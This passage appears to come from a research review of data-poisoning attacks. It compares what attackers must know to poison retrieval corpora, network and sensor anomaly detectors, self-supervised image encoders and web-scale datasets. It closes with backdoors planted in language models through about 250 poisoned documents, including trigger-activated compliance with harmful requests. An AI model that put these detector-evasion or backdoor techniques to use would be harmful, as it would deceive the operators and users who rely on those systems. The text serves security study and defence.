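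These attackers need little knowledge but a lot of access. Adding one per cent means adding nearly 90,000 entries to MS MARCO, or 1.4 million to a collection of 138 million documents. When the first attacker added only 0.1%, its share fell to 41.3% on HotpotQA, 15.2% on MS MARCO and 17.2% on Natural Questions. The attacker also writes the embeddings directly and attaches any text they like. Someone who can only submit documents can't do this, because the operator's encoder calculates the embeddings. The most plausible route is probably a fourth one that Li and colleagues tested, in which the attacker downloads a public data set that comes with embeddings, adds entries and publishes it again. This attacker has all the data because it is public, and their share was 71% to 76% on three such data sets.

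### Adding documents instead of embeddings

An attacker who submits documents has to find text that the encoder will put in the right place. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, did this for an attacker who knows the encoder but not the questions, which is what they mean by "unsupervised". The attacker starts from a real document and trains a small network to change its representation so as to minimise

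> L_MSE − min(L_CE, 5)

L_MSE is low when the representation stays close to the original. L_CE is high when a second network, which turns representations back into text, no longer produces the original words. The cap of 5 keeps the second goal from outweighing the first. The resulting document is nonsense to a reader, but the encoder gives it a representation similar to the original's.

In one experiment, the attacker copied only the top result of a search, without seeing the question. The attacker's fake document appeared in the top ten results for 32% to 50% of the questions, depending on which of six question sets was used. An older method, which replaces one word at a time, reached 45% to 77%, but it took about four times as long on average and produced text that an automatic filter could spot more easily. Both attackers needed to know one stored document and the encoder, much like the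 attacker who hides an item in a cluster.

To affect questions in general, the attacker divided the whole collection into clusters and imitated the document nearest the centre of each. Li and colleagues argue that a real attacker could obtain a sample of the collection by running searches, but their experiment used all of it. On Touché-2020, a collection of 382,545 documents for finding arguments, they report a high success rate after adding about 38 fake documents, or 0.01% of the collection. But the measure was lenient, because an attack counted as a success if a fake document ranked above at least one relevant document, and each question in Touché-2020 has 19 relevant documents on average. The attack was less successful on the other two collections, where questions have fewer than three.

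Li and colleagues also tested the attack without knowledge of the search model. They built the fake documents for one encoder, SimLM, and tested them on four other models. These documents transferred better than the older method's on most collections. Documents with 30% of their words replaced at random transferred better still, but they kept so much of the original text that a reader may still have found them useful.

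## What can partly informed attackers do to anomaly detectors?

Network operators rarely know which of their recorded traffic was malicious, so their anomaly detectors learn what is normal from all of it. Anyone who can send traffic through the network can therefore influence what the detectors learn. Traffic also changes over time, so operators retrain their detectors regularly. A patient attacker can add slightly unusual traffic, wait until a detector has learned it as normal, and then add traffic that is a little more unusual.

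In this setting, the ground-truth label marks a piece of traffic as normal or part of an attack. Intruders know the label of their own traffic because they sent it. They don't need the labels of other traffic, since they only want their own attack to pass as normal.

### How the PCA detector works

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. An internet provider can use it to detect denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. The provider measures the total traffic on each link between its hubs. It does not directly see how much travels from a particular entry hub to a particular exit hub, which network engineers call a flow. The detector works in four steps:

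1. Record the traffic on every link for a week, in five-minute windows, and subtract each link's average.
2. Find the direction in which the measurements vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. On Abilene, a US research network with 54 measured links, four directions captured most of the variation.
3. Split each new measurement into a part that lies along these directions and a remainder, called the residual.
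4. Raise an alarm if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold that normal traffic should seldom reach.

In symbols, the detector raises an alarm if

> ‖(I − VVᵀ)(x − c)‖² > Q

where x is the new measurement, c is the average, the columns of V are the main directions, and Q is the threshold.

PCA treats large variation as normal, so an attacker can hide a future flood by making traffic vary more along the flood's route. Suppose a detector monitors two links with unrelated traffic and keeps only one direction. Traffic on link 1 is always 10 units above or below its average, a variance of 100, and traffic on link 2 is always 5 units above or below its average, a variance of 25. PCA picks link 1 as the main direction, so a flood on link 2 goes entirely into the residual and raises an alarm.

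To prevent this, the attacker has to push the variance of link 2 above 100 during the training week. Suppose they add 12 units of traffic in half of the windows:

| Attacker's method | Traffic on link 2, compared with its original average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| No added traffic | −5 or +5 | 25 |
| Add 12 units at random | −5, +5, +7 or +17 | 61 |
| Add 12 units when traffic is already high | −5 or +17 | 121 |

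Both attackers add the same amount of traffic, but only the one who watches the link succeeds. That attacker's traffic makes link 2 PCA's main direction, so a flood there leaves no residual. An attacker who adds traffic at random would need more than 17.3 units per window to succeed, compared with 10 for the one who watches.

### Three levels of knowledge on the same network

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, ran this comparison on traffic that Abilene carried in 2004. All their attackers know that the provider uses PCA, and add traffic along the flow that they plan to flood the following week. They can't delay or remove other people's traffic. They differ in what they know about it:

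- **Uninformed:** the attacker knows nothing about the traffic and decides at random in each window whether to add a fixed amount.
- **Locally informed:** the attacker knows the current traffic on the link where their own traffic enters the network, perhaps because they have hacked a router. They add nothing when this traffic is below average. Otherwise they add (y − α)^θ, where y is the current traffic, α is the average, and θ sets the strength of the attack.
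- **Globally informed:** the attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add traffic anywhere. Rubinstein and colleagues consider this unrealistic and include it to find the limits of the method.

The globally informed attacker tries to maximise the size of the flood that will go undetected, for a given total of added traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues could not solve this problem exactly, so they solved a simplified version. In that solution, the attacker adds traffic only along the flow they plan to flood. The freedom to add traffic elsewhere therefore made no difference, and the gap between the two informed attackers mainly reflects the difference in what they know.

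To measure success, Rubinstein and colleagues simulated a flood on each of the 144 flows in each of the 2,016 windows of the test week, or about 290,000 floods. They then counted those that raised no alarm:

| Attacker | Average increase in traffic on the affected links | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0% | 3.67% |
| Uninformed | 10% | below 28% |
| Locally informed | 10% | 28% |
| Globally informed | 10% | 38% |

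The uninformed attacker, whose results appear only in a graph, did worst. The globally informed attacker, who knew everything, raised the share of missed floods by 34 percentage points. The locally informed attacker, who watched a single link, raised it by 24 points, about 70% as much.

The exact figures depend on the experiment's details. In a preliminary version, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) reported 24% for the locally informed attacker with the same 10% increase. They also found that keeping more main directions did not protect the detector.

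An attacker with a 28% chance of escaping detection could try again in another window, as Rubinstein and colleagues point out. But every failed attempt raises an alarm, and success may depend more on the flow than on the timing, in which case retrying would help little. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, a thesis that extends the study, Nelson (2010) found two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles that were easy to flood undetected without any poisoning. Their traffic lay almost entirely along the detector's main directions. An attacker who knew this and had a victim on that route would not need to poison the detector first.

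Adding more traffic made the attacks much stronger. With 30% more traffic, the globally informed attacker escaped detection about 90% of the time, although the provider might well notice so large an increase. With 20% more, the locally informed attacker made the detector little better than guessing at every threshold, so the provider could not have solved the problem by making the detector more sensitive.

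False alarms were harder to measure because nobody had labelled the Abilene traffic, which may have contained real attacks. Rubinstein and colleagues treated traffic as normal if it was close to a smoothed forecast. They knew the labels of their simulated floods, as a real attacker would, but had to estimate the labels of everything else.

### Poisoning over several weeks

An attacker with more time can start by adding a small amount of extra traffic and increase it every week. Rubinstein and colleagues call this the Boiling Frog attack. They assumed the provider retrains the detector each week on the previous week's traffic, after deleting every window that raised an alarm. The attacker used the locally informed method and increased the average traffic on the affected links by a fixed percentage per week.

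The detector missed half of the floods after three weeks of 5% weekly growth, and more than 70% when the growth was 15%. Nelson reports that even at 2%, it missed more than half after ten weeks.

A locally informed attacker who poisons a single week must add about 18% more traffic to make the detector miss half of the floods. Three weekly increases of 5% add up to about 16% if they compound, so the gradual attack needs almost as much traffic in the end. Its advantage is that no week looks very different from the one before. With weekly growth of 5% or less, the detector flagged only about 5% of the added traffic. With 15% growth, it flagged a much larger share at first, but within a month the poisoning had reduced that share to a similar level.

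These results come from simulated traffic, while the single-week results come from real traffic. Abilene's traffic changed so much from week to week that the PCA detector often performed badly even without an attacker. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, had also found the method hard to tune in practice. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that steady traffic, as in the simulation, should make the detector's task easier, so its failure there is a bad sign for real networks. But changes in real traffic could also disrupt a ten-week attack.

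### A detector that resists outliers

ANTIDOTE is also the name of the detector that Rubinstein and colleagues designed to resist these attacks. Like PCA, it finds the main directions in the data, but it measures variation with the median absolute deviation instead of the variance. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the values from their own median.

For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3, the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 1. If an attacker changes the 5 to 100, the median absolute deviation is still 1, while the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 43.6. An attacker has to control half of the values to make the median absolute deviation as large as they like. ANTIDOTE also uses a median instead of the average to find the centre of the data, and sets its threshold to allow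 for occasional large residuals.

In Nelson's tests, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the PCA detector for the same amount of added traffic. It was slightly worse than PCA overall without an attacker, but better once the attacker added 5%. It also held up better against gradual poisoning. With weekly growth of 2%, it missed fewer than 20% of the floods after ten weeks. Faster growth worked at first but became less effective because ANTIDOTE flagged more and more of the added traffic as abnormal and excluded it from training.

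ANTIDOTE also reversed the ranking of the attackers. The globally informed attacker, who had done best against PCA, did worst against ANTIDOTE, while the uninformed attacker's method remained effective. Nelson explains that random additions shift about half of windows by the same amount, which makes it hard for any method of this kind to tell original from shifted traffic.

The globally informed attacker knew all the traffic but had planned for the wrong detector, so knowing the data was useful only when combined with knowing the algorithm. None of the three attackers adapted their method to ANTIDOTE, so the results probably overstate how well it would resist an attacker who knows the provider uses it.

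### How far can an attacker move the centre?

For a simpler detector, one can calculate the most that any attacker can achieve. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that averages recent data and raises an alarm for any item more than a distance r from that average, called the centroid. The detector is "online" because it updates the centroid after every new item.

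An attacker who wants the detector to accept a distant item has to drag the centroid towards it. The best way is to add items at the very edge of the accepted region, on the side facing the target. If the detector remembers n items and replaces a random one each time, every such item moves the centroid by r/n on average. After i items, the centroid has moved by

> D = i/n

measured in multiples of r. If the detector instead remembers everything, each new item counts for less than the last, and the centroid moves by at most ln(1 + i/n).

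Suppose that n is 1,000 and the target is three radii from the centroid, so the attacker has to move the centroid by two radii. This takes 2,000 items if the detector keeps only 1,000, but at least 6,389 if it discards none. Keeping every item is safer, but it makes the detector adapt more and more slowly to real changes.

This calculation assumes that all the new data come from the attacker. Normally other people's data arrive as well and pull the centroid back. Let ν be the share of new items that the attacker supplies. In units of r/n, each of the attacker's items pushes the centroid forward by 1, and each normal item pulls it back by D on average. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the average displacement can never exceed

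> ν/(1 − ν)

however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centroid by only 5.3% of the radius. Reaching the target in the example would take two-thirds of the data.

This limit assumes that the detector learns from every normal item. In practice, a detector that ignores the items it flags will also ignore some normal ones once the centroid has moved, and this increases the attacker's share of what it learns. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the share of normal items that raise an alarm exceeds a limit α, the operator restores an earlier, safe version of the detector and temporarily stops it from learning. The average displacement then cannot exceed

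> (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

The next table compares the two limits:

| Attacker's share of new data | Detector learns from every normal item | Detector ignores flagged items, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% of the radius | 2.0% of the radius |
| 5% | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 25% | 26% |
| 50% | 100% | 102% |

The safeguard reduces protection only slightly, but it requires the operator to recognise false alarms. Someone has to check at least some of the flagged items and decide whether they are attacks, which amounts to labelling them.

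Kloft and Laskov also tested an attacker with full control of the data, using 250 recorded web requests and 20 types of real attack programs. The attacker had to replace between 0% and 35% of the requests before the detector accepted an attack. The attacker built valid requests by joining pieces of ordinary ones and putting the result in a part of the message that web servers should ignore.

The centroid moved about half as fast as the formula i/n predicts, so the hardest attack needed a displacement of roughly 0.17 radii. To achieve that, an attacker needed to supply at least about 15% of the traffic on average. But many of the attacks were much closer to normal requests, and a smaller share would be enough for those.

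### How much does the attacker need to know about the centre?

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker always knows exactly where the centroid is. They argue that a network attacker can collect almost the same data as the detector by listening to traffic going to the same application. This would give the attacker an estimate of the centroid, which may be slightly wrong.

An error of this kind hinders the attacker only slightly. Suppose the estimate is off by 10% of the radius, in an unknown direction. The attacker can place items 0.9 radii from the estimated centroid. These are always within one radius of the real centroid, so the detector accepts them all. The centroid moves 10% more slowly on average, and the limit on how far it can move also drops by 10%, from 5.3% of the radius to 4.7% for an attacker who supplies 5% of the data. Halving the attacker's share of the data would reduce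 the limit by more than half, so for this detector that share matters much more than the precision of the attacker's knowledge.

An attacker with no estimate would have to guess which items the detector will accept, and rejected items do not move the centroid.

### Falsifying sensor readings

Industrial plants also use anomaly detectors, which learn from sensor readings such as pressures and water levels. Some use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. The reconstruction error serves the same purpose as the residual in PCA. Mohus and Li found that most published attacks on autoencoders alter the input to a trained model instead of poisoning its training data.

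An intruder who is tampering with a plant's equipment can falsify sensor readings to hide it, which is called a concealment attack. What the intruder needs to know depends on which sensors they can alter. Suppose two gauges on a pipe normally show the same pressure, and the detector has learned to raise an alarm if they differ by more than 3. The pressure is 50 when the intruder opens a valve and lowers it to 40 at gauge A. An hour earlier, both gauges showed 44.

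| What the intruder does | Gauge A reports | Gauge B reports | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the readings alone | 40 | 50 | Yes |
| Replays A's reading from an hour ago | 44 | 50 | Yes |
| Replays both readings from an hour ago | 44 | 44 | No |
| Copies B's current reading to A | 50 | 50 | No |

If two gauges, A and B, should give matching readings, an intruder who can alter both needs only a recording of normal operation to evade the detector, and doesn't have to know anything about it. An intruder who can alter only A must be able to read B and know that the two should match. Control over more sensors can therefore make up for a lack of knowledge.

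In a system with dozens of sensors, an intruder who controls only a few has to keep the false readings consistent with all the others, and the sensors may be related in complicated ways. Knowing the detector's model would help a great deal, because the intruder could test false readings on a copy before sending them. Replaying recorded readings from every sensor avoids this problem, but it can still fail if the detector also checks something the intruder can't change, such as the time of day or the commands sent to the pumps.

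## Can a model be poisoned through unlabelled training data the attacker has not seen?

Intruders who poison an anomaly detector can often watch some of the traffic it learns from, but someone who posts photos on the web, hoping that a company will train on them, can't see the rest of the company's data. A few bad photos among millions also do little general harm, so such an attacker usually plants a backdoor, which lets the model work normally until an input contains the trigger.

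A simple way to poison a supervised model is to add a trigger to some training images and give them all the same wrong label. Unlabelled data has no labels to change, so the attacker has to tie the trigger to a class in some other way.

### How an encoder learns a trigger

Self-supervised encoders learn by matching two altered copies of the same image. Suppose an attacker pastes the same small coloured square onto many photos of dogs. If the square survives in both copies, the encoder can match them by recognising the square, which is easier than recognising a dog because the square always looks the same. The square appears only with dogs, so the encoder learns to give it features like a dog's. If someone later trains a classifier on these features, it may classify a picture of a ship with the square on it as a dog.

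Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, explain the effect with a simple model. Let f(x) be the features of a photo and f(r) the features of the trigger, and suppose that a photo with the trigger has the features (1 − α)f(x) + αf(r). Training increases the similarity between the two copies, which is the product of their features:

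> (1 − α)² f(x)·f(x⁺) + α² f(r)·f(r⁺) + α(1 − α)[f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺)]

The ⁺ marks the second copy. The first term rewards the encoder for matching the photo with itself, the second for matching the trigger with itself, and the third for giving the trigger and the photo similar features. With α = 0.3, the terms have weights of 0.49, 0.09 and 0.42, so the third term's pull between trigger and photo is almost as strong as the normal training signal from the first. If all the photos show dogs, the trigger's features move towards those of dogs, but if the photos come from many classes, the pulls point in different directions and largely cancel.

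Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, tested whether the trigger has to be in both copies. They put the trigger on 650 images of one class in ImageNet-100, a set of photos in 100 classes. After training the encoder MoCo v2 and a classifier on its features, they added the trigger to the test images. On average, the classifier assigned 461 of the 4,950 test images from other classes to the attacker's class, compared with 23 when the training data contained no trigger. It assigned 52 when only one of the two copies could contain the trigger during training.

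The attack had little effect on two older training methods that don't match copies of an image. The poisoned versions made 58 and 63 such errors, while the clean versions made 47 and 49. But switching to these methods as a defence would greatly reduce accuracy. Classifiers built on them were right only about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for MoCo v2.

Li and colleagues also found evidence that the trigger must survive the alterations. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a square at random positions fooled the classifier 33% of the time, while a square always in the same corner, where cropping often removes it, did no better than chance.

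### Attacks that need images of one class

Saha and colleagues' attacker never sees the training data and doesn't know the model, but needs 650 images, all of one class. The experiment used the data set's labels to find them. A real attacker could collect 650 photos of dogs without those labels, since anyone can recognise a dog, but it would take some work.

An attacker who ignores classes needs to poison many more images. Saha and colleagues put the trigger on 6,500 random images, 5% of the data, and accuracy on test images with the trigger was 4.9 percentage points lower than for a clean model. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, all from one class, lowered that accuracy by 4.5 points. The effect of poisoning random images also depended heavily on the trigger. One of the five lowered accuracy by 16 points, while another had no effect.

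Li and colleagues' own attack, CTRL, replaces the square with a pattern too faint for people to see, repeated across the whole image so that cropping can't remove it. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 62% to 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 39% on ImageNet-100, depending on how the victim trained the encoder. Making the pattern stronger in the test images, which requires no further access to the training data, raised success on CIFAR-10 to as much as 99%.

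The paper describes CTRL's attacker as having a small set of images from the target class. But in a data set with 100 classes of equal size, 1% of the data is as many images as there are in a whole class.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, reduced what the attacker needs to three images. Their attack, CorruptEncoder, cuts the object out of each photo and pastes it onto unrelated backgrounds, with the trigger elsewhere in the picture. When the training program takes two random crops of the picture, one may show only the object and the other only the trigger. The encoder can then match the crops only by giving the object and the trigger similar features.

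With 650 such pictures, or 0.5% of the data, the attack succeeded 72% to 96% of the time on four classification tasks. On the same tasks, Saha and colleagues' attack succeeded 1% to 14% of the time and CTRL 18% to 35%, although both had 650 images of the target class to work with.

A trigger in only one copy worked for CorruptEncoder but not for Saha and colleagues, probably because of what else that copy showed. In their test, the copy with the trigger usually also showed part of the dog, so the encoder could ignore the trigger and still match the copies. It can't do that when the copy contains only the trigger and some background.

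Zhang and colleagues' attacker doesn't see the training data or know how the victim trains the encoder. However, the three photos came from the test set of the classification task under attack, so they resembled the images the classifier had learned from. Photos from elsewhere might work less well. The attack also depends on crops that are far apart. When Zhang and colleagues took both crops from nearby parts of the image, the success rate fell from 90% to 1%, but the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images also fell, by about 5 points.

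Threat models in this field often don't mention that the attacker needs images of one class. *DEFUSE* (2026), a defence that finds backdoors by reconstructing images from their features, assumes an attacker who knows only that the victim uses self-supervised learning. This assumption covers what the attacker knows about the training process, but not which images they must find before they can start.

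### Finding a class without labels

Labelling some data, such as electron microscope images of cells, takes expertise that few people have. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who has a copy of an unlabelled data set but can't label it. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the images and offers the altered data set as an unofficial download.

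Wang and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the images, both using features from a self-supervised encoder. The first clusters the features with k-means and takes images from one of the smaller clusters, which tend to be purer. The second searches for a group of images that are similar to each other and unlike the rest. In the next table, success is the share of triggered test images that the classifier puts in the attacker's class. An attacker without labels can't name that class in advance, so they counted whichever class received the most triggered images as the attacker's.

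| How the attacker chooses images | CIFAR-10, purity | CIFAR-10, success | ImageNet-100, purity | ImageNet-100, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 11% | 15% | 2% | 1% |
| By k-means | 87% | 99% | 94% | 40% |
| With labels, same class as k-means | 100% | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| By similarity | 90% | 88% | 99.7% | 74% |
| With labels, same class as similarity | 100% | 95% | 100% | 75% |

Purity is the share of the chosen images that belong to their most common class. The attack was between 0.5 and 13 percentage points less effective without labels, and almost useless when the images were chosen at random. Wang and colleagues report a gap of less than 1 point between the similarity method and the attack with labels. That is correct for ImageNet-100, but the gap on CIFAR-10 is 7 points.

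The k-means results may be too favourable. K-means starts from random positions, and in some runs the chosen cluster had a purity of only about 20%. The table shows a run that Wang and colleagues describe as good, but an attacker would need labels to tell a good run from a bad one. Another run, with a purity of 45%, produced a much weaker backdoor. K-means also worked best when the number of clusters equalled the number of true classes, which the attacker might not know. The similarity method gives the same answer every time and avoids both problems.

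The comparison with labels covers only one training method, SimCLR. For three others, the similarity method succeeded 41% to 62% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 50% to 74% on ImageNet-100.

This attacker must have all the training data, but not its labels. CorruptEncoder's attacker needs three recognisable photos and none of the training data. The next table lists what each attack requires on ImageNet-100. The experiments used different encoders and image sizes, so the success rates are only roughly comparable.

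| Attack | Images of one class the attacker must recognise | Sees the training data? | Share poisoned | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 650 | No | 0.5% | 9–29% |
| CTRL (Li and colleagues) | About 1,300 | No | 1% | 20–39% |
| CorruptEncoder (Zhang and colleagues) | 3 | No | 0.5% | 96% |
| Similarity method (Wang and colleagues) | None | Yes | 0.6% | 50–74% |

### A backdoor in a clustering model

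*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* applies the same idea to clustering. Its attack, HBDCC, mainly targets CC, one of the six models that Chhabra and colleagues attacked with their generator. CC learns to match two altered copies of each image and to put both in the same cluster. A trigger that survives in both copies can therefore influence the clusters directly.

In the paper's threat model, the attacker has no access to labels. But in the main experiments, each true class has its own trigger during training, and each test image receives a trigger that belongs to a different class. The researchers needed labels for both steps. Choosing the trigger at test time would be easy for a real attacker, who can see what their own picture shows, but assigning triggers during training would require them to sort part of the training data by class.

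According to the paper, the experiments use class identities only to decide which images to poison and to compare scopes of attack, and the victim's training uses no labels. But the threat model concerns what the attacker knows, and the attacker chooses which images to poison. The published algorithm picks images without regard to class, but the main results come from the version with a trigger for each class. Judging by Wang and colleagues' results, an attack that picks images at random could be much weaker.

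An attacker might use clusters from a similar model in place of the true classes. That could work on ImageNet-10, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, because a clean CC model clusters it with 89.5% accuracy. It would be harder on ImageNet-Dogs, a set of 15 dog breeds, where CC reaches 36.6%.

The paper also compares poisoning every class of ImageNet-10 with poisoning only one:

| Poisoned classes | ACC without trigger | ACC with trigger | NMI with trigger |
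|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 88.4% | 73.3% | 0.56 |
| One | 89.3% | 80.5% | 0.75 |

The results for all ten classes use 10% poisoning. The triggers lowered a clean model's accuracy by only 0.5 points, so the damage comes from what the poisoned model has learned.

An attacker may not need to recognise every class to do this much damage. In a separate test that poisoned one class, three different triggers reduced accuracy to 77.9%, 73.2% and 83.1%. The most effective trigger lowered accuracy as much as poisoning all ten classes did, although NMI stayed higher, at 0.69. However, this test also poisoned 10% of the data. If that means 10% of the whole ImageNet-10 data set, as the paper defines it, the attacker altered 1,300 images, which is every image in the class.

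The results on STL-10 look worse for the victim. Accuracy with the trigger was 9.3%, 10.4%, 9.6% and 8.4% when the attacker had poisoned 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the images. With ten classes, accuracy can't fall below 10% if clusters are matched to classes anew on the triggered images. Three of these figures are below 10%, so they must come from an earlier matching, presumably one fitted to images without triggers. The paper doesn't explain how it matched clusters to classes.

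The 10.4% figure probably also comes from an older matching. If it came from a new one, the clusters would carry almost no information about the classes, and NMI would be close to zero. NMI was 0.44, so many images of the same class must still have been grouped together, but in the wrong cluster.

The mismatched triggers could explain this, because they may make whole classes swap clusters, and an earlier matching of clusters to classes counts the swapped images as errors. Such a swap would matter to an operator who has named the clusters, but much less to one who only wants similar images grouped together. The accuracies on STL-10 therefore overstate how much the attack broke up the groups.

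HBDCC requires no knowledge of the victim's model. The same poisoning method reduced the accuracy of three other clustering models on ImageNet-10 from about 90% to 29%, 66% and 71%.

### When the victim has a few labels

In semi-supervised learning, a model learns from a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled one. It predicts labels for the unlabelled images and then trains on those predictions. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, exploited this process to make a model misclassify one particular image.

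Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify a certain photo of a truck as a bird. They take a bird photo from the labelled set and add a series of unlabelled images that blend gradually from the bird into the truck. The model learns the labelled bird and gives the same label to the most similar blend. It then trains on that prediction, labels the next blend a bird too, and eventually does the same for the truck. Carlini points out that the method resembles the bridging attacks on clustering.

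On CIFAR-10, the victim had 40 labelled images and about 50,000 unlabelled ones. Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled data, or about 50 images, worked in seven of eight attempts against FixMatch, a leading method at the time. Across three methods and three data sets, the attack succeeded 67% of the time when 0.1% of the unlabelled data was poisoned and 91% of the time at 0.5%. More accurate methods were more vulnerable, probably because they learn more from the unlabelled data.

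This attacker doesn't need to see the unlabelled data, but has to know one image in the labelled set. That is hard when the set has only 40 images. Carlini suggests the attacker might learn of one through a data leak, or by testing a trained model for signs that it was trained on a given image.

Carlini also tested an attacker who knows none of the labelled images. This attacker starts from some other photo of a bird and links it to further images, to make it more likely that the model labels it correctly. The next table adds up the results for three methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers:

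| What the attacker knows | Successes with 0.5% poisoned | Successes with 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| One labelled image | 43 of 48 | – |
| No labelled images | 17 of 48 | 24 of 48 |

Knowing a single labelled image more than doubled the success rate. In every attempt without one, the model still misclassified the target image, but not always as the class the attacker wanted. An attacker who only wants the truck to go unrecognised could therefore succeed without the labelled image.

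An attacker who has not seen the training data can also use knowledge of the model's starting point. Many developers begin with a public model and train it further. An attacker with that model's weights can slightly alter the picture of the truck until the public model classifies it as a bird, then start the series with the altered picture. This worked better than the original attack because the two ends of the series were much closer together.

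*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025), a defence against backdoors in semi-supervised learning, instead assumes an attacker who has access to the unlabelled data and knows the classification task, but has neither the labelled set nor the model.

### Getting images into a public data set

All these attacks assume that the poisoned images end up in the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an attacker could make sure they do.

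Many large image collections, such as LAION-400M with its roughly 400 million entries, are lists of web addresses with a caption for each image. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original websites, and some of those websites' domain names have since expired. Someone who buys an expired domain can put new images at the old addresses, and everyone who downloads the collection afterwards will receive them.

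Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for a year. The same sum would buy 0.01% of COYO-700M, a similar collection. The attacker needs only the published list. To find out whether people still download such collections, they bought expired domains from ten of them and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

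The attacker can replace an image but not its caption. The data set's publisher makes the captions public, though, and they often name what the image shows, so the attacker can use them much like labels to choose which images to replace. For example, an attacker who wants a model to mistake a particular picture for a bird can look for captions about birds and buy the domains that host those images.

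Carlini and colleagues simulated this by replacing 1,000 images, about 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. They then trained a model to match images with text, and it misclassified the chosen image as the attacker intended in 60% of cases. In a second test, they tried to make a filter for sexual and other unsafe content flag a harmless image, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

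Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already poisoned a collection this way and found none. In one collection of 3 million images, a single domain had changed hands and was serving different images, but these were advertisements. After the researchers' warning, maintainers of six of the ten collections adopted a check based on hashes, short codes calculated from each file. If an image has changed, its code no longer matches. But harmless changes, such as resizing, also change the code.

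Text collections have a similar weakness. Wikipedia publishes copies of all its articles on a fixed schedule and copies them in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the false text stays in the published copy.

An attacker can use a published list or schedule to decide where to place material. If a company gathers its own data and keeps its sources secret, the attacker lacks this help but can still post material widely and hope the company collects some of it.

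### A fixed number of documents for language models

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples even when the model is larger and learns from more text. Until recently, researchers usually described a poisoning attack on a language model by the percentage of the training data that the attacker controls, which implied that larger models should be safer. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

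The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained the larger models on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase came before meaningless text. The aim was to make the model write normally until the trigger phrase appears, then produce gibberish.

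The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. Souly and colleagues measured its effect using perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They considered a rise of 50 a noticeable deterioration, and the trigger caused rises of more than 200.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
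| Text in 250 poisoned documents | 420,000 tokens | 420,000 tokens |
| Share poisoned | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. Far fewer poisoned documents are enough, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the greater amount of clean text.

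An attacker who poisons a language model doesn't need to know anything about the other training documents. They don't need to find a class either, because a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and the poisoned document contains both the trigger and the text the attacker wants to follow it. An image encoder has no such text to learn from, so attackers have to tie the trigger to a class through the images they choose.

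In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning, a later stage of training on example requests and answers. The attack aimed to make a model comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to its success. But this attacker writes the answers as well as the requests, so the data is labelled.

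The study's largest model is small by current standards. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and more complex ones, such as harmful actions by an AI agent in certain situations, might need more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the further training that companies use to make language models helpful and safe. They put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker's gibberish would have to get past any filter for low-quality text.

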